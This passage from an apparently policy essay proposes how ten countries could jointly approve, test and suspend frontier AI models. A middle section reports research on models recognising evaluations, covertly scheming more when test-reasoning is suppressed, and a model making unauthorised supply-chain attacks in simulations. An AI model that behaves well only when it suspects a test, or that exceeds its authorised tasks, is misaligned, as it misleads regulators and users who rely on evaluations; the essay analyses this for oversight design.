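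| New tools, weaker filters or an always-on agent | The body repeats the affected tests, and regulators reconsider the uses |
| Substantial further training, or a test score above an agreed limit | The body examines the model again |
| Publishing the weights | The body makes a separate decision |

Somebody still has to decide which class a change belongs to, and a developer has reason to choose the lightest. A *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough in stated conditions, makes the choice easier to check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a model that anyone with an account can use. The case leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and surrounding software, and a further margin for extra training. Once improvements use up these margins, the developer must write a new case.

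A safety case would also help the ten regulators find what doesn't apply locally. If the argument assumes that the developer's staff review suspicious accounts, Kenya can ask whether any of them read Kiswahili. But critics say safety cases give false assurance, since a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. The body should accept a safety case only with the test results that support it.

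Ball and Ramakrishnan would deal with constant change by regulating the developer instead of the model. The rules would cover a company when, for example, its yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. Regulators would then look at how the company handles risk in general, including how it protects its secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with finance and insurance, where risky products also change fast.

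Overseeing the developer has a practical advantage for ten countries, because the body could inspect the company once and let it make minor changes without asking. But a well-run company can still release a dangerous model, and inspecting the company would not show Brazil what a particular model can do. It also would not cover a small firm that retrains a downloaded copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models should still play a secondary role. Oversight of the developer fits the top row of the table well, but someone still has to test the model for the lower rows.

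### Whether a second laboratory gets the same result

If Brazil's regulator repeats one of the body's tests and gets a different score, the difference may be due to chance. In the cybersecurity part of the 2025 exercise, testers ran two models on 79 hacking tasks, ten times per task. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the tasks, and the other did so in 39. Two laboratories that each ran every task only once could therefore have reported quite different results without either making a mistake.

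The uncertainty in that exercise fell over the first five runs and then levelled off. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations (2025)* found that the stability of results depends on how hard the task is and how capable the model is. Reports of a single run don't show how stable the results are. The body should therefore send regulators the exact model version, the settings, the tools, the number of runs and complete logs. The two laboratories can then agree in advance how large a difference between their scores should trigger an investigation.

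Larger differences arise when laboratories test for different behaviours. OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised tasks better than its predecessor and, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. On 28 September 2026 UK AISI, Britain's testing institute, reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve overall while getting worse in one respect. A regulator that only repeated OpenAI's tests would have missed the increase in supply-chain attacks.

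According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American institutes do not use standard tests. Standard tests would reduce costs and make results easier to compare, but if the institutes standardised everything, they would more often make the same mistakes.

A harder problem is that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. Given one of each, the weakest models picked out the test about 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best. The study measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked, and they may not think about it unprompted.

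A model's ability to recognise tests matters if it changes how the model behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. The paper also shows how badly this could mislead a regulator. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, the limit is 10%, and being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points. The model passes, but in real use it schemes 25% of the time.

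Other evidence is more mixed. *SayDo (2026)*, a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But suspecting a test did not consistently change what models did. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then followed the unsafe instruction.

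Developers sometimes distrust their own test results because the model may have recognized the test. Anthropic said it did not publish full results from a set of blackmail and murder scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often said that they looked like tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

For the ten countries, this means that a second laboratory can reproduce a score without confirming that the model is safe. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the body and Brazil will both see good behaviour, even if they ask different questions. A separate test doesn't remove this shared mistake, because its cause is in the model.

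Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest repeating the same task in a setting that resembles ordinary use and reporting the difference. If nobody can build such a setting, they would limit the claim to behaviour under test. They also suggest changing the methods regularly and involving institutions in several countries, since developers could train models to pass any fixed test. This is a good argument for the 15 days of independent testing. A regulator could make its tests look less like well-known ones by taking tasks from hospitals or banks in its own country.

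National regulators can rely more on the body's evidence for refusing a model than on its evidence for approving one. If the body sees the model break into a well-defended network, every regulator can conclude that the model is able to do so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. A finding that the model rarely does something harmful is much weaker, because it depends on the model behaving the same way outside the test.

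### Whether anyone can withdraw the approval

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but may not be able to switch it off for only one group of users. That is why Anthropic suspended two models for everyone after the American order of June 2026, although the order applied only to foreign nationals. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig has since advised developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

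More simply, the ten regulators could ask the developer to show that it can switch the service off in one country and leave it running elsewhere. The developer can sort customers by the country of their account, payment and connection, which is easier than establishing citizenship. Each regulator should watch the developer do this for its own country before launch.

Some users will get around a national block by disguising their location or buying access from a company abroad. The block would still work on hospitals, banks and schools, which have to obey the law. It would do little against criminals, and nothing against attackers in another country where the model remains available. So a regulator can protect its citizens from a bad medical chatbot alone, but it needs the other nine regulators' help to protect them from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

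The strongest objection to applying aviation's system to AI is that nobody can recall a model's weights once outsiders have copied them. The only adequate response is to require approval before the weights are published. The first approval should cover only a service the developer hosts. If the developer later wants to publish the weights, the body should test the model with its filters off, because anyone who downloads it can remove them. The safety case would also need a much larger margin to allow for improvements that outsiders might make for years afterward.

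Someone who steals a model's file can run it without approval, so the approving body should inspect the developer's security before it approves even a hosted service. Regulating the developer is more useful against theft than any test of the model.

### Who may refuse and who may suspend

The agreement between the ten countries would have to settle these powers before anyone needed them. One workable division is as follows, with time limits that are only suggestions:

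| Decision | Who makes it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the model | The body | All ten countries |
| Refuse a use, or every use | A national regulator | Its own country |
| Suspend in an emergency | A national regulator, which gives the others its reasons within a day | Its own country |
| Suspend everywhere in an emergency | The body, for 14 days unless members vote to extend | All ten countries |
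| Publish the weights | The body and the host regulator, which must both agree | Everywhere, permanently |

A national regulator needs the power to refuse a model even when it accepts all the international body's findings. Suppose the body reports that the model completes 4% of its simulated attacks on power grids. Brazil might tolerate 5% and Kenya only 2%. More testing won't settle their disagreement about acceptable risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set such limits.

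Other industries state their limits as probabilities of harm. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on, and recommend relying mainly on limits on a model's capabilities. The ten countries would therefore do better to file limits on test scores than on expected deaths.

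Suspending a model should be easier than refusing to approve it, because there is no time to gather proof in an emergency. A suspension should also expire sooner than a refusal, or a government could use it to keep a foreign competitor out. After the June order, Anthropic itself supported a power to block unsafe deployments, provided it was part of "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

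Canada hosts the data centres, so it could switch the model off for all ten countries or ignore the body's order to do so. The founding agreement should bind Canada to carry out any suspension the body orders and to explain any it imposes itself, much as ITER's members accepted French nuclear law in advance. If Canada broke the agreement, the other nine could still block the service at home. Canadian, French and Japanese officials could help test the model, but they should not vote on disputes about it, since companies in their countries own the developer.

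### When the body and a regulator disagree

Suppose the international body has approved the model and Brazil then finds that it helps users defraud pensioners in Portuguese. Brazil suspends the model and sends the body its test. The body and a third laboratory that neither side chose each repeat the test within, say, ten working days. If they confirm the result, the body restricts the model everywhere or requires a better filter. If they can't, Brazil may keep its suspension, but other countries need not follow. The body should publish both sets of results so that other regulators can judge for themselves.

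If Brazil only wants a stricter limit on fraud, no tests need repeating. Its refusal stands, and the developer can decide whether a safer version for Brazil is worth the cost.

The opposite disagreement is harder. Suppose the body suspends the model everywhere because the model can plan attacks on power grids, but Kenyan hospitals rely on it to read scans. Kenya might accept the finding and still believe that cutting off its hospitals would cause more deaths than it prevented. If Kenya could overrule the body completely, attackers could use the model from there, and the suspensions in the other nine countries would do much less to prevent attacks.

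A narrow exception would deal with most of this. The developer could keep the service running, without tools that operate other computers, for hospitals that Kenya's regulator chose. Meanwhile, the international body would check whether access was adequately restricted to those hospitals. If it was not, the hospitals would lose the model, so Kenya's regulator should ask them to have a substitute ready before it approves that use.
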